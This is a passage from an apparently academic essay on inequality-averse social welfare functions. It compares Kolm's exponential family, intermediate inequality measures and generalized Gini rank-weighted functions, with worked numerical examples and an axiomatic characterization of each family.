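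At α = 0.1, the rate doubles with every 6.9 units of the gap, so it is 1.11 for a gap of 1 unit and about 22,000 for a gap of 100. In a population with gaps of both sizes, a judge who wants a noticeable aversion to the small ones has to accept near-absolute priority for the worse-off across the large ones. The power mean has a milder version of this problem. At η = 1, the rate is 100 when one person has 100 times another's utility.

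Unequal weights multiply the rate by the poorer person's weight divided by the richer person's. With weights of 0.2 for the poorer person and 0.8 for the richer, a rule dividing a fixed total stops narrowing the gap at (log 4)/α, or 13.9 units when α = 0.1. This limit is a difference between the two utilities, rather than a ratio as in the power means.

Kolm's function also limits how much one person can lose for the sake of another's gain. Suppose two people start at the same level and one gains without limit. The gainer's exponential term shrinks to zero, so the other person's can at most double before social welfare falls below its starting point. The other person can therefore lose at most (log 2)/α, or 6.9 units at α = 0.1. With 99 gainers, the remaining person can lose at most (log 100)/α, or 46 units at the same α.

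Every positive α gives this protection, whereas a power mean gives it only if η exceeds 1. However, the maximum loss is the same at every starting level. With one gainer, a person at 1,000 never has to go below 993, while a person at 5 may have to go down to −1.9. If a life below zero is not worth living, the person at 5 has too little protection.

### The Kolm index

Subtracting M from the mean μ gives Kolm's index of inequality. With equal weights it is

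K = μ − M = (1/α) log((1/n) Σ e^(α(μ − uᵢ))).

K is an amount of utility per person. At α = 0.1, K is 0.66 for X and 0.03 for Y. The people in X could therefore give up an average of 0.66 units each for perfect equality without changing social welfare. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises μ and M by that amount, so K does not change.

Welfare is the mean minus Kolm's index K, whereas with Atkinson's index it is a percentage of the mean. If K rises by 0.5, the mean must also rise by 0.5 to keep welfare the same. That is a 10 per cent increase for a population with a mean of 5, but only 0.1 per cent for one with a mean of 500.

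### The unit of α

The exponent αu must be a pure number, so the unit of α is one over the unit of utility. Suppose utility is life expectancy in years and α is 0.1 per year. A gap of 10 years then gives an exchange rate of e¹, or about 2.7. Converting the data to months but keeping α at 0.1 changes the gap to 120 and the rate to e¹², or about 163,000.

Multiplying all utilities in the example by ten has the same effect. At α = 0.1, X (10, 40, 100) scores 20.5 and Y (30, 40, 50) scores 36.9, so Y is now better. At X, a marginal unit of utility for the worst-off person counts e⁹, or about 8,100, times as much as one for the best-off. At Y the ratio is still 7.4, well above the 2.5 units the best-off person loses for each unit the worst-off gains in moving from X to Y.

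Whether this reversal is a fault depends on why the numbers rose. If everyone became ten times as well off, the gaps are also ten times as large, and someone who cares about gaps has reason to change the ranking. If only the unit changed, no one is better or worse off, so the ranking should stay the same. α then has to fall to 0.01, which gives scores of 43.4 and 39.7 and puts X first again. A reported α therefore cannot be interpreted without the unit of utility, whereas η needs no conversion when the unit changes.

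*Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States to achieve walkable cities* (2024) uses the function to assess distances to supermarkets and deals with the unit by scaling a chosen aversion parameter to the data. This makes the parameter easier to choose, but the scaling factor has to be the same for all the distributions being compared. Separate factors would give each distribution a different α, so the comparison would not use a single exchange rate.

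### Kolm's case against percentages

Kolm objected to scale-invariant measures in a two-part article of 1976, using evidence about pay. Ostasiewicz (2017) recounts in *Comparing Some Properties of Leftist and Rightist Measures of Inequality* that the Grenelle agreements, which followed the French general strike of 1968, raised all pay by 13 per cent. Many of the lower-paid felt cheated because they thought inequality had increased. A 13 per cent raise adds 130 francs to a wage of 1,000 and 650 francs to a wage of 5,000, so the gap grows from 4,000 to 4,520 francs. Kolm also cited French trade unionists who felt that equal percentage raises had widened inequality in their industry.

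Kolm called an inequality measure "rightist" if equal percentage changes in all incomes leave it the same, and "leftist" if equal absolute changes do. A "centrist" measure rises when all incomes grow by the same percentage and falls when they all grow by the same amount. The political labels make sense only when incomes are rising. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017), in *Global Inequality*, mention the sailors of the British Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon, who in 1931 opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day. The sailors were among the lower-paid, but they made a "rightist" complaint, that the cut took a larger percentage of their pay than of the officers'.

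Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues illustrate the weakness of relative measures with a society in which every income doubles. The richest person can now buy two yachts instead of one, and the poorest two chickens instead of one, but a relative measure of inequality does not change. Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, gives the example of two people whose incomes rise from (1, 100) to (2, 105). Relative inequality falls sharply, since one income doubles while the other grows by 5 per cent, yet the richer person receives five of the six new units.

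Absolute measures have an equally awkward implication. They treat the income distributions (1 million, 2 million) and (0, 1 million) as equally unequal, since subtracting a million from each income in the first gives the second. Subramanian calls this morally odd, because the first distribution has two millionaires and the second has a millionaire and a destitute person.

He also offers formal arguments against both views. Scale invariance makes (0, 1) and (0, 100) equally unequal, although the rich person has become richer and the poor person still has nothing. This conflict is real but arises only when someone has exactly zero. He objects that translation invariance makes (0, 1) as unequal as (99, 100), which is almost the same as (100, 100), and concludes that the principle conflicts with continuity. This goes too far, because the standard deviation is continuous and translation-invariant,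 yet it is 0.5 for (0, 1) and 0 for (100, 100). The example does show that when the total is small, an absolute measure can assign very little inequality to a society in which one person has everything.

These examples are all about income and do not carry over directly to utility. If utility is the square root of income, incomes of 0 and 1 million give utilities of 0 and 1,000, while incomes of 1 million and 2 million give 1,000 and 1,414. The utility gap is 1,000 in the first case and 414 in the second, so the Kolm index of utilities is much lower in the second case.

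The dispute disappears if utility is logarithmic in income. With u = log y, e^(−αu) equals y^(−α), and M is the logarithm of the power mean of incomes with q = −α, so Kolm's function of these utilities ranks income distributions the same way as that power mean. The 13 per cent raise adds about 0.12 to everyone's utility, so the Kolm index of utilities does not change. The trade unionists' complaint therefore supports an absolute view of income inequality, but it is weak evidence for choosing the Kolm family over the power means as a rule for utilities.

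Whether income inequality rises or falls can depend on whether it is measured in ratios or differences. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimate that, among all the world's people, relative inequality fell steadily from 1975 to 2010, mainly because inequality between countries fell, while absolute inequality rose throughout. They also find that absolute inequality would still have been much higher in 2010 than in 1975 if every country had kept its actual average income but had the low domestic inequality of the Nordic countries.

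### Intermediate measures

Kolm's centrist attitude leaves open how far a measure should lean towards proportional or equal changes. Eichhorn (1988), in *On a Class of Inequality Measures*, studied mixtures of the two that leave inequality the same. Walter Bossert and Andreas Pfingsten developed the idea in 1990 with a parameter θ between 0 and 1. In their approach, inequality stays the same if each person with income x receives a further κ(θx + 1 − θ), where κ sets the total amount of growth. Everyone receives the same amount at θ = 0 and the same percentage increase at θ = 1. With θ = 1/2 and κ = 1, the incomes (1, 4, 10) become (2, 6.5, 15.5), and the two distributions count as equally unequal.

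Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, asked which other views of this type are possible. He considered changes that multiply every income by one number and then add another, and required "equally unequal" to be a consistent relation. He proved that, apart from the absolute view, every such view has a reference level d, and inequality stays the same when everyone's distance from d changes by the same factor. The relative view has d = 0. Bossert and Pfingsten's view has a negative d, equal to −(1 − θ)/θ, or −1 at θ = 1/2. A positive d gives what Ebert calls "ultra-rightist" views, which he expects to have few adherents. With d at 1,000, for example, (2,000, 4,000) is as unequal as (3,000, 7,000), although the lower income has grown by 50 per cent and the higher by 75 per cent.

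Ebert finds that the separable welfare functions for these intermediate views are modified versions of Atkinson's. They subtract d from each utility, take the power mean and add d back. With the geometric mean and d = −10, X scores 4.55 and Y scores 3.98, so X is better, whereas Y was better at d = 0.

Kolm's function is the limit of these shifted power means as d falls and η rises in proportion. The exchange rate between people at 1 and 10 is ((10 − d)/(1 − d))^η, which is 1.82 at d = −10 and η = 1, and 2.35 at d = −100 and η = 10. Continuing in the same proportion, the rate approaches 2.46, which is Kolm's rate at α = 0.1. The two families are therefore the ends of a continuum, and choosing a place on it means choosing the level from which to measure people's advantages.

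Critics of the intermediate measures have focused on units. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues consider it highly desirable that changing the currency never affects which of two distributions counts as more unequal. *Rankings of income distributions* (2008) shows that Bossert and Pfingsten's index fails this test and that Kolm's own intermediate measures may fail it too. The problem arises because the 1 in θx + 1 − θ is one unit of currency. To keep inequality unchanged at θ = 1/2, people with incomes of 1 and 10 must receive extra income in the ratio 1 to 5.5. In a currency worth a tenth as much, their incomes are 10 and 100, and the ratio becomes 1 to 9.2. As with α, restating the parameter whenever the unit changes solves the problem, so I don't consider the failure decisive.

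Some measures avoid the problem. Manfred Krtscha's 1994 index is the variance divided by the mean. For (1, 4, 10) it is 2.8. It rises to 5.6 if all incomes double and falls to 0.93 if everyone receives 10 more, as the centrist attitude requires. *Intermediate Inequality and Welfare. The Case of Spain, 1980-81 to 1990-91* (del Rio and Ruiz-Castillo, 1996) treats inequality as unchanged when a fraction π of any extra income is divided according to existing shares and the rest equally. If incomes are 200 and 800 and π is one half, an extra 100 units leave inequality unchanged when 50 are divided as 10 and 40 and the other 50 as 25 and 25, giving (235, 865).

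Zheng (2004), in *On Intermediate Measures of Inequality*, found that each intermediate measure then available tends towards a relative or an absolute measure as inequality-neutral changes accumulate. Bossert and Pfingsten's becomes relative as incomes grow, because a fixed d matters less, while Krtscha's becomes more nearly absolute. Ebert's survey of questionnaire studies gives some reason to tolerate this drift, because none of the views won universal consent and people's attitudes changed with the size of the incomes.

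Del Rio and Ruiz-Castillo found that inequality in household spending in Spain fell in relative terms but rose in absolute terms between 1980–81 and 1990–91. They therefore calculated how the overall verdict depends on π. For the population as a whole, assuming that larger households save a good deal by sharing, inequality fell if π is above 0.90 and rose if it is below 0.75. Between these values, inequality was about the same in both periods.

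## The Gini family: weights set by rank

To compute a generalized Gini function, sort the utilities from worst off to best off, multiply each one by the weight of its position, and add up the results:

W = λ₁u₍₁₎ + λ₂u₍₂₎ + … + λₙu₍ₙ₎.

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. The rank weights λ are nonnegative and never increase with position, so λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0. Each rank weight applies to whoever occupies that position, unlike an individual weight in a power mean, which is attached to a particular person.

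With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, X = (1, 4, 10) scores 0.5 + 1.2 + 2 = 3.7, and Y = (3, 4, 5) also scores 1.5 + 1.2 + 1 = 3.7. Going from X to Y, the worst-off person gains 2 units and the best-off loses 5, so Y scores higher exactly when λ₁ is more than 2.5 times λ₃. Here λ₁ is exactly 2.5 times λ₃, so X and Y tie. With equal weights of 1/3, W is the mean and X scores higher. If λ₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, W is the minimum and Y scores higher.

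Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves everyone's rank and therefore their weight unchanged. Multiplication scales the score by the same factor, and addition changes it by the added number times the sum of the weights. Neither change alters the order of distributions when applied to all of them, so the Gini family has both the scale invariance of the power means and the translation invariance of the Kolm functions. It also accepts negative utilities.

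The weights don't have to add up to 1. Pardeshi and colleagues set every weight to 1 for the utilitarian case, which gives X a score of 15 instead of 5. This doesn't change the ranking for a fixed population, but the score must be divided by the sum of the weights to give the equally distributed equivalent. Errors in the utilities can also produce larger errors in the score. If each utility is off by at most 0.5, the score can be off by up to 0.5 when the weights add up to 1, and by up to 1.5 when three people each have a weight of 1. The weights below add up to 1.

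### The Gini index as a loss of welfare

Most people know the Gini index as a measure of income inequality, drawn as an area between a diagonal and a curve of cumulative income shares. Corrado Gini showed in 1912 that the same number can be calculated from the income gaps between pairs of people, and the rank weights follow directly from that calculation.

Draw a person at random from X, note the utility, and draw again from all three people. There are nine equally likely pairs. The worst-off person supplies the lower utility (or the only one, if the same person comes up twice) in five of them, the middle person in three and the best-off person in one. On average, the lower utility is

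(5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 10)/9 = 3.

This is a generalized Gini function with weights (5, 3, 1)/9. The lower of two numbers is also their average minus half the gap between them, so the same 3 must equal the mean utility minus half the average gap. In X the mean is 5 and the average gap over the nine pairs is 4, and 5 − 2 is indeed 3. The Gini index G is half the average gap divided by the mean, or 0.4 for X. Therefore

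W = μ(1 − G),

where μ is the mean. For Y the function gives 32/9, or 3.56, and the index is 0.11. In a population of n people, the person at rank k supplies the lower utility in 2(n − k) + 1 of the n² pairs, which gives the general weights λₖ = (2n − 2k + 1)/n² that appear in the survey by Xu (2004), *How Has the Literature on Gini's Index Evolved*.

Xu reads an index of 0.3 as meaning that 70 per cent of total income, divided equally, would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution. In X, the index is 0.4, so 9 of the 15 units would produce the same welfare if everyone had 3. This reading depends on the weights (5, 3, 1)/9, and someone with other views about inequality has no reason to accept it.

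Published formulas for the Gini index differ slightly. Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, leaves out the pairs that match each person with themselves, as statisticians commonly do when they estimate the index from a sample. The index of X then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the implied weights become (2, 1, 0)/3. The best-off person has no weight, so the welfare function violates strong Pareto. The difference between the formulas is negligible with thousands of people.

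### One parameter for the weights

Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, gave the weights a parameter δ of at least 1:

λₖ = ((n + 1 − k)^δ − (n − k)^δ)/n^δ.

When δ is a whole number, W is the expected lowest utility among δ random draws from the population. The chance that every draw comes from rank k or above is ((n + 1 − k)/n)^δ, and the chance that every draw comes from above rank k is ((n − k)/n)^δ. The difference, which is the weight on rank k, is the chance that the person at that rank is the worst-off person drawn. One draw gives the mean, two give the ordinary Gini case, and a very large number will almost certainly include the worst-off person in the population.

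| δ | Weights for three people | X = (1, 4, 10) | Y = (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 | 2.11 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.87, 0.13, 0.004 | 1.42 | 3.14 |

Nanak Kakwani arrived at the same one-parameter index in 1980 by extending Sen's measure of poverty, as Yitzhaki (1983) notes in *On an Extension of the Gini Inequality Index*. The parameter is defined differently in different papers, so readers have to check which definition is used. In *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025), the parameter is 2 for the utilitarian case and 3 for the ordinary Gini case, so δ is that parameter minus 1.

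Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, trace the formula to two requirements. The weights before normalization, counted from the best-off person down, should not depend on population size, and replacing a population with several exact copies of itself should not change the evaluation. The ordinary weights are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and so on. If every person in X is duplicated, the two best-off people share a weight of 1 + 3 = 4, the next two share 12 and the last two share 20. These are in the same proportion as 1, 3 and 5, so the score is still 3. The simpler weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 fail the second requirement, because they give X a score of 3.5 but two copies of X a score of 3.29.

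Someone who compares distributions only within one population of fixed size needs neither requirement and can use any non-increasing weights. With any such weights, W is a mixture of averages over the worst-off people. For X, the worst-off person has 1, the two worst-off people average 2.5, and all three average 5. The ordinary Gini weights mix these averages in the proportions 2 : 4 : 3, which again gives 3. Mixing them equally gives 2.83 and corresponds to another established index of inequality, named after the statistician Carlo Bonferroni.

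Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The measurement of welfare change*, see no firm ethical reason for preferring one set of weights to another, so they look for comparisons that come out the same under every set. It follows from the mixture that one distribution is at least as good as another under every generalized Gini function if its worst-off person has at least as much as the other's, its two worst-off people together have at least as much as the other's two, and so on up to the whole population. The running totals are 1, 5 and 15 for X and 3, 7 and 12 for Y. Y is ahead on the first two and X on the third, so their ranking depends on the weights.

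Bossert and Dutta prove that the same test works for changes in welfare. Suppose two countries have three people each. The worst-off person gains 2 units in the first country, the middle person gains 2 in the second, and nobody changes rank. Starting from the worst-off person, the running totals of the gains are 2, 2, 2 in the first country and 0, 2, 2 in the second, so welfare improves at least as much in the first country under every generalized Gini function. If the second country's middle person gains 3 units instead, the totals cross, and which country improves more depends on the weights. Such agreement is rare in practice, and Bossert and Dutta conclude that unambiguous comparisons of welfare change are very hard to make.

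### Weymark's axiom and the order of people

John Weymark gave the whole family an axiomatic basis in *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981). His main axiom, weak independence of income source, concerns income from several sources, such as wages and rent. If two distributions differ only in wages, the rent that people receive should not affect which distribution is better. Crucially, the axiom applies only if wages and rent put people in the same order from poorest to richest. In symbols, if x, y and z all list the same people in that order, then

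x is at least as good as y if and only if x + z is at least as good as y + z.

Suppose the best-off person in both X and Y receives another 10 units, so that z = (0, 0, 10). The ordinary Gini score rises by 1.11 in both cases, from 3 to 4.11 for X and from 3.56 to 4.67 for Y, so Y is still better. Kolm's function with α = 0.1 violates the axiom here. It ranks X above Y before the addition, but ranks Y + z = (3, 4, 15) above X + z = (1, 4, 20) afterwards. The geometric mean also violates the axiom, since adding 10 to everyone reverses its ranking of X and Y.

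If the 10 units now go to the worst-off person, then z = (10, 0, 0). X becomes (11, 4, 10) and scores 6.78, while Y becomes (13, 4, 5) and scores 5.33. The ranking has reversed, but the axiom does not apply because the new source puts people in a different order. A second source of advantage can offset the first when it goes to people who are otherwise badly off, and the size of the offset depends on the distribution. Without the restriction, the axiom would rule out aversion to inequality. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if adding any vector must preserve the ranking, then continuity and strong Pareto allow only weighted sums, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

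Bossert and Dutta, whose proof closely follows Weymark's, add conditions including continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle. Weymark's axiom makes the function a weighted sum as long as people keep their order, anonymity applies the same weights to every other order, and the Pigou-Dalton principle makes the weights fall strictly from each rank to the next. This strict fall excludes both the mean and the minimum, which remain as limits. Ebert later characterized all three families together, using a separability condition limited to distributions in which people have the same order.

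Other derivations lead to the same functions. Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, start with distributions that have the same total and then extend their axioms to all distributions. According to Araar and Duclos, Ben Porath and Gilboa's central condition is that making the same transfer between people at neighbouring ranks in two distributions never changes which distribution is better. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) derives a Gini function by applying axioms from decision theory to convex curves like those of cumulative income shares.

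Weymark's axiom is easier to accept for incomes than for utilities, because income comes in separate amounts that can be added, such as wages and rent, and lifetime well-being does not. Still, z can represent a pattern of gains, for instance from a medical advance that helps the better-off more. The axiom then requires that such gains never change the ranking of two policies, however much they widen the gaps between people. Someone who thinks that wide gaps make helping the worst-off more urgent should reject it.

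Pardeshi and colleagues call the family's characteristic property "rank-based inequality sensitivity" and credit it to Weymark. They take it to mean that the order of the utilities matters but not whose they are. The second condition is anonymity, which a power mean with equal individual weights also satisfies. The Gini family differs in that the weight of a person's utility depends only on how many people are worse off and how many are better off. The family is sensitive to inequality because the weights fall from the worst off to the best off. With equal weights, rank would make no difference.

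### An unaffected person can change the ranking

The middle person has 4 in both X and Y. If this person has 100 instead, the ordinary Gini function no longer ranks Y above X:

| Middle person's utility | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 4, 10): 3.00 | (3, 4, 5): 3.56 | Y |
| 100 | (1, 100, 10): 15.00 | (3, 100, 5): 14.44 | X |

In both rows, moving from X to Y gives the worst-off person 2 units and takes 5 from someone else. Each unit gained has a weight of 5/9, so the gain is worth 10/9. In the first row the loser is the best-off person, whose units have a weight of 1/9, so the loss is worth 5/9. In the second row the loser ranks second, where each unit has a weight of 3/9, so the loss is worth 15/9. The ranking of X and Y flips when the unaffected person's utility passes 7.5. This cannot happen under a separable rule, such as a power mean or Kolm function.

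Egalitarians who care about how people stand relative to one another may welcome the flip. Araar and Duclos quote Sen's remark that one might want the social value of a person's welfare to depend crucially on the levels of others. They show how the Gini function does this, using the sociological idea of relative deprivation. A person's deprivation is their average shortfall from everyone in the population, counting zero for anyone who has no more than they do. In X, the person at 1 has shortfalls of 0, 3 and 9, which average 4. The person at 4 has an average shortfall of 2, and the person at 10 has none. The average deprivation is therefore 2, and subtracting it from the mean of 5 gives the Gini score of 3. When the best-off person loses 5 units, the others' deprivation falls and no one's rises. Once someone else has 100, the person who loses the 5 units is also behind somebody, so the loss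 adds to their own deprivation.

This defence is less convincing if the unaffected person has 10.01. The ranking flips in the same way, but it is hard to see how being 0.01 behind one other person could make a 5-unit loss so much worse.

Those who accept separability consider the flip a mistake. The worst-off person stays at 1 instead of rising to 3 because a third person, whom the choice does not affect, is rich. This is also an odd result for a rule meant to express concern for the worse off. Gini functions are also harder to apply in practice. Using one to evaluate a programme that affects one village requires knowing where the villagers rank in the whole population, while a separable rule requires only the utilities of the people affected. If the population includes past generations, the choice may even depend on how well people lived centuries ago.

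Gajdos (2001), in *Les fondements axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités*, doubts that everyone would accept separability for income distributions. He recommends the Gini indices and their generalizations because they rest on weaker axioms and can represent a wider range of opinions. This is true of the broadest version, which transforms each income before applying the rank weights and so includes separable functions as special cases. The plain Gini functions drop separability but require Weymark's axiom, which most separable functions violate. They represent different opinions from the power means and are not more general.

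### A constant exchange rate until people change places

With power means and Kolm functions, the exchange rate between two people moves smoothly as the gap between them closes. In the Gini family it is a ratio of two weights:

value of a unit to the poorer person = λ(poorer rank)/λ(richer rank) units to the richer person.

The ordinary Gini rate between the worst-off and best-off of three people is 5 in X, in (4.99, 5, 5.01) and in (1, 5, 1,000,000). At η = 1, the power mean's rates in the same three cases are 10, about 1.004 and 1,000,000. Anyone who thinks inequality is trivial when small and grave when extreme will find that the Gini function gives the worst-off too much extra weight in the second case and too little in the third. Araar and Duclos cite a passage in which Ben Porath and Gilboa themselves call this the most salient drawback of linear measures.

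The rate jumps when two people change places. Suppose we can keep helping the worst-off person in X by taking 2.5 units from the best-off person for each unit gained. The Gini rate of 5 justifies every step until the distribution is (3.4, 4, 4), where the best-off person has come down to the middle person's level. Any further loss would put the donor in the second rank, where the rate is only 5/3, so the transfers stop. Under the geometric mean they stop earlier, at (2.5, 4, 6.25), where the ratio between the two people has fallen to 2.5. Solutions under a Gini function often contain exact ties like the one at 4, because a range of losses per unit gained leads to the same stopping point.

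On a graph of distributions that are equally good, these jumps appear as kinks wherever two people are equally well off. With two people, the ordinary weights are (3, 1)/4. Starting from (5, 5), if either person loses a small amount, the other must gain three times as much to keep the score the same. Even a small gap therefore lowers the Gini score in proportion to its size, by 0.05 at (4.9, 5.1) and by 0.5 at (4, 6). The geometric mean falls by only 0.001 at the first point and by 0.10 at the second, about a hundred times as much.

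Because the rate is constant, there is also no limit to what one person may have to give up. Starting again from (5, 5), the first person can lose all 5 units if the second gains 15, since (0, 20) also scores 5. If the second gains still more, the first can fall below zero. Kolm functions, and power means with η above 1, guarantee the first person some minimum here. A Gini function does so only if the best-off position has no weight, in which case gains to the best-off person don't count.

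### Transfers in the middle and at the bottom

A small transfer of a given size from a richer person to a poorer one, if it leaves everyone's rank unchanged, lowers the Gini index in proportion to the number of ranks between them. A transfer between neighbours has the same effect anywhere in the distribution, and one from the very top to the median has half the effect of one from the very top to the very bottom. Gastwirth argues against the common criticism that the index is too sensitive to the middle of the distribution. He traces it to Atkinson's 1970 article, which concluded that the index gives more weight to transfers in the centre than to those at the tails.

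Gastwirth's formula is correct, but it does not refute Atkinson. The formula shows that transfers in the middle have no special importance if they cross the same number of ranks as transfers elsewhere, whereas Atkinson's point concerns transfers across the same income gap. Suppose six people have utilities of 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10. A small transfer from the person at 4 to the person at 1 crosses one rank. A transfer of the same size from 7 to 4 also spans 3 units, but it crosses three ranks because two people are in between, so the ordinary Gini function values it three times as much. Real incomes also cluster around the middle, so a given income gap spans more ranks there.

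The second comparison is more troubling for a rule about utilities. The person at 1 is much worse off than the person at 4, yet the Gini function rises more when the person at 4 is helped, because more people are near that level. Power means with η above 0 and Kolm functions with α above 0 always rise more from the transfer lower down when the two gaps are equal.

When two transfers span the same income gap and the same number of ranks, which one is better depends on how the weights fall from rank to rank. *Using the Zeta Function to Explain 'Downside' and 'Upside' Inequality Aversion* (Subramanian 2022) starts with incomes of (10, 20, 30). Moving 5 units from the middle person to the poorest gives (15, 15, 30), and moving 5 from the richest to the middle gives (10, 25, 25). The ordinary Gini weights fall by the same step from each rank to the next, so both results score 16.67. If the steps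 get smaller towards the top, as they do for δ above 2, the transfer to the poorest is better. If they get larger, as they do for δ between 1 and 2, the transfer from the richest is better. At δ = 1.5, the transfer to the poorest scores 17.89 and the transfer from the richest scores 18.16.

Subramanian defends the second attitude as reasonable. In (15, 15, 30), one person has twice as much as each of the others, and someone may care most about curbing wealth at the top. This view is plausible for incomes but harder to defend for utilities, where it leaves the worst-off person at 10 when 15 was possible with the same total. Anyone who uses the one-parameter family and chooses a δ below 2 to express mild aversion to inequality also adopts this attitude, perhaps without noticing.

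Other weights emphasise both ends of the distribution. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, replace the gap between two random draws with the range among n draws, divided by n. They apply their index to household wealth from 2000 to 2023. On the ordinary Gini index, China has resembled Canada and the United Kingdom since 2010, although its richest 1 per cent and richest 10 per cent have held larger shares of wealth. With ten draws, China's index rises above theirs and approaches that of the United States. Subtracting the new range measure from the mean, instead of half the average gap, gives another member of the Gini family. In a large population, its weights for ten draws are twice the average at the very bottom and zero at the very top, but stay within about 4 per cent of the average between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The function is therefore almost utilitarian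 about transfers between people in the middle.

Whatever the rank weights, the exchange rate between two people depends on their ranks and not on the size of the gap between them. Araar and Duclos make it depend on the gap as well by combining Atkinson's function, applied to each income, with Donaldson and Weymark's rank weights. When the combined function is applied to utilities, the exchange rate is the ratio of the rank weights times (richer/poorer)^η. With δ = 2 and η = 1, the rate between the worst-off and best-off people in X is 5 × 10 = 50, and it falls as their utilities move closer together. The combined function scores 2.05 for X and 3.49 for Y. It keeps scale invariance but loses translation invariance, and its rank weights still make it non-separable.

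## Which axioms single out each family

Each of the three families contains exactly the rules that satisfy a certain list of axioms. All three lists include continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle, and they differ only on separability, scale invariance and translation invariance. Separability requires that a comparison not depend on the utility of unaffected people. Scale invariance requires that multiplying all utilities by the same positive number never change the ranking, and translation invariance requires that adding the same number to all of them never change it. Anonymity excludes unequal individual weights, so the power means and Kolm functions below have equal ones.

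### Why separability leads to a sum

Suppose there are at least three people. A ranking then satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability if and only if it compares sums of the form

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is a continuous function that always rises. Blackorby and colleagues prove this by combining two older theorems. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that for any continuous ranking there is a continuous function f that gives better distributions higher numbers. Strong Pareto makes f rise with each person's utility, and anonymity makes it symmetric.

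Separability means that one can evaluate any group of people without looking at the rest. W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that when these groups overlap, the function must be a sum with one term per person, or a rising transformation of such a sum. Symmetry then lets every term use the same function g, and the Pigou-Dalton principle requires g to rise ever more slowly.

The theorem requires at least three people, because with two people separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, and rules that are not sums also satisfy the axioms. One example is the two-person Gini function with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. It assigns 1 to (0, 4) and (1, 1), 2 to (0, 8), (1, 5) and (2, 2), and 5 to (4, 8) and (5, 5). If a sum g(x) + g(y) reproduced these ties, we could scale g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The tie at 1 would then give g(4) = 2. The ties at 2 would give g(8) = 2g(2) and g(5) = 2g(2) − 1, and the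 tie at 5 would give 2 + g(8) = 2g(5). Together these equations imply g(2) = 2 = g(4), which is impossible because g must be increasing.

Blackorby and colleagues also describe a derivation that covers two-person populations. It replaces separability with the condition that giving each member of any group the group's own equally distributed equivalent makes a distribution neither better nor worse. Under the geometric mean, for example, X = (1, 4, 10) is as good as (2, 2, 10). The ordinary Gini function violates this condition because it gives (1, 4) an equivalent of 1.75, but (1.75, 1.75, 10) scores 2.67 and X scores 3. Together with continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto, the condition again leads to a sum, with the same g for every population size.

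### Powers, logarithms and exponentials

The invariance axioms determine g by restricting the exchange rate between two people. If g′ is the slope of g, a small unit of utility for someone at level a is worth g′(a)/g′(b) units for someone at level b. Under scale invariance, this rate must stay the same when both levels change by the same factor λ. Set b = 1 and choose the scale of g so that g′(1) = 1. The condition then becomes

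g′(λa) = g′(λ) · g′(a) for all positive λ and a.

Suppose the slope is 1 at level 1 and 1/2 at level 2. The equation then makes it 1/4 at 4, 1/8 at 8 and √(1/2) at √2. It fixes the slope at every fractional power of 2, and these levels lie so close together that the slopes at all other levels are fixed too. The only free choice is the slope at 2. If we write it as 2^(−η), the slope at any level u is u^(−η), so g is the function Atkinson used, a logarithm when η is 1 and a power otherwise. This gives the power means with q = 1 − η, and the Pigou-Dalton principle requires η to be above 0. Atkinson assumed the sum, which here follows from axioms.

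The argument assumes that g is differentiable everywhere. This excludes no cases, because under scale invariance a kink at one positive level would imply a kink at every positive level, which is impossible for an increasing function.

Translation invariance requires the rate to stay the same when both levels rise by the same amount. If we now choose the scale so that g′(0) = 1, the condition is

g′(a + b) = g′(a) · g′(b).

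The slope of g at 1 determines its slope at 2, at 3, at 1/2 and so on. If we write the slope at 1 as e^(−α), then g′(u) = e^(−αu). When α is 0, g(u) = u. Otherwise g(u) = −e^(−αu)/α, which ranks distributions as Kolm's function does. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires α > 0.

Under both axioms, the slope of g must be exponential and also satisfy scale invariance. The slope at 2 divided by the slope at 1 is e^(−α). Doubling both levels gives the slope at 4 divided by the slope at 2, which is e^(−2α). Scale invariance requires these ratios to be equal, so α must be 0 and the only rule left is the utilitarian sum.

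The result for translation invariance covers all real utilities, but the one for scale invariance covers only positive ones. If utilities can also be negative, scale invariance allows only g(u) = u^r above zero and −β|u|^r below zero, where r and β are positive. With r = 1/2, an extra unit counts twice as much for someone at −1 as for someone at −4, so the rule favours the better-off person. With r above 1, the rule favours the better-off among people above zero. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, the only rules of this kind that never favour the better-off have r = 1 and β of at least 1. These rules add up utilities but count each unit below zero β times.

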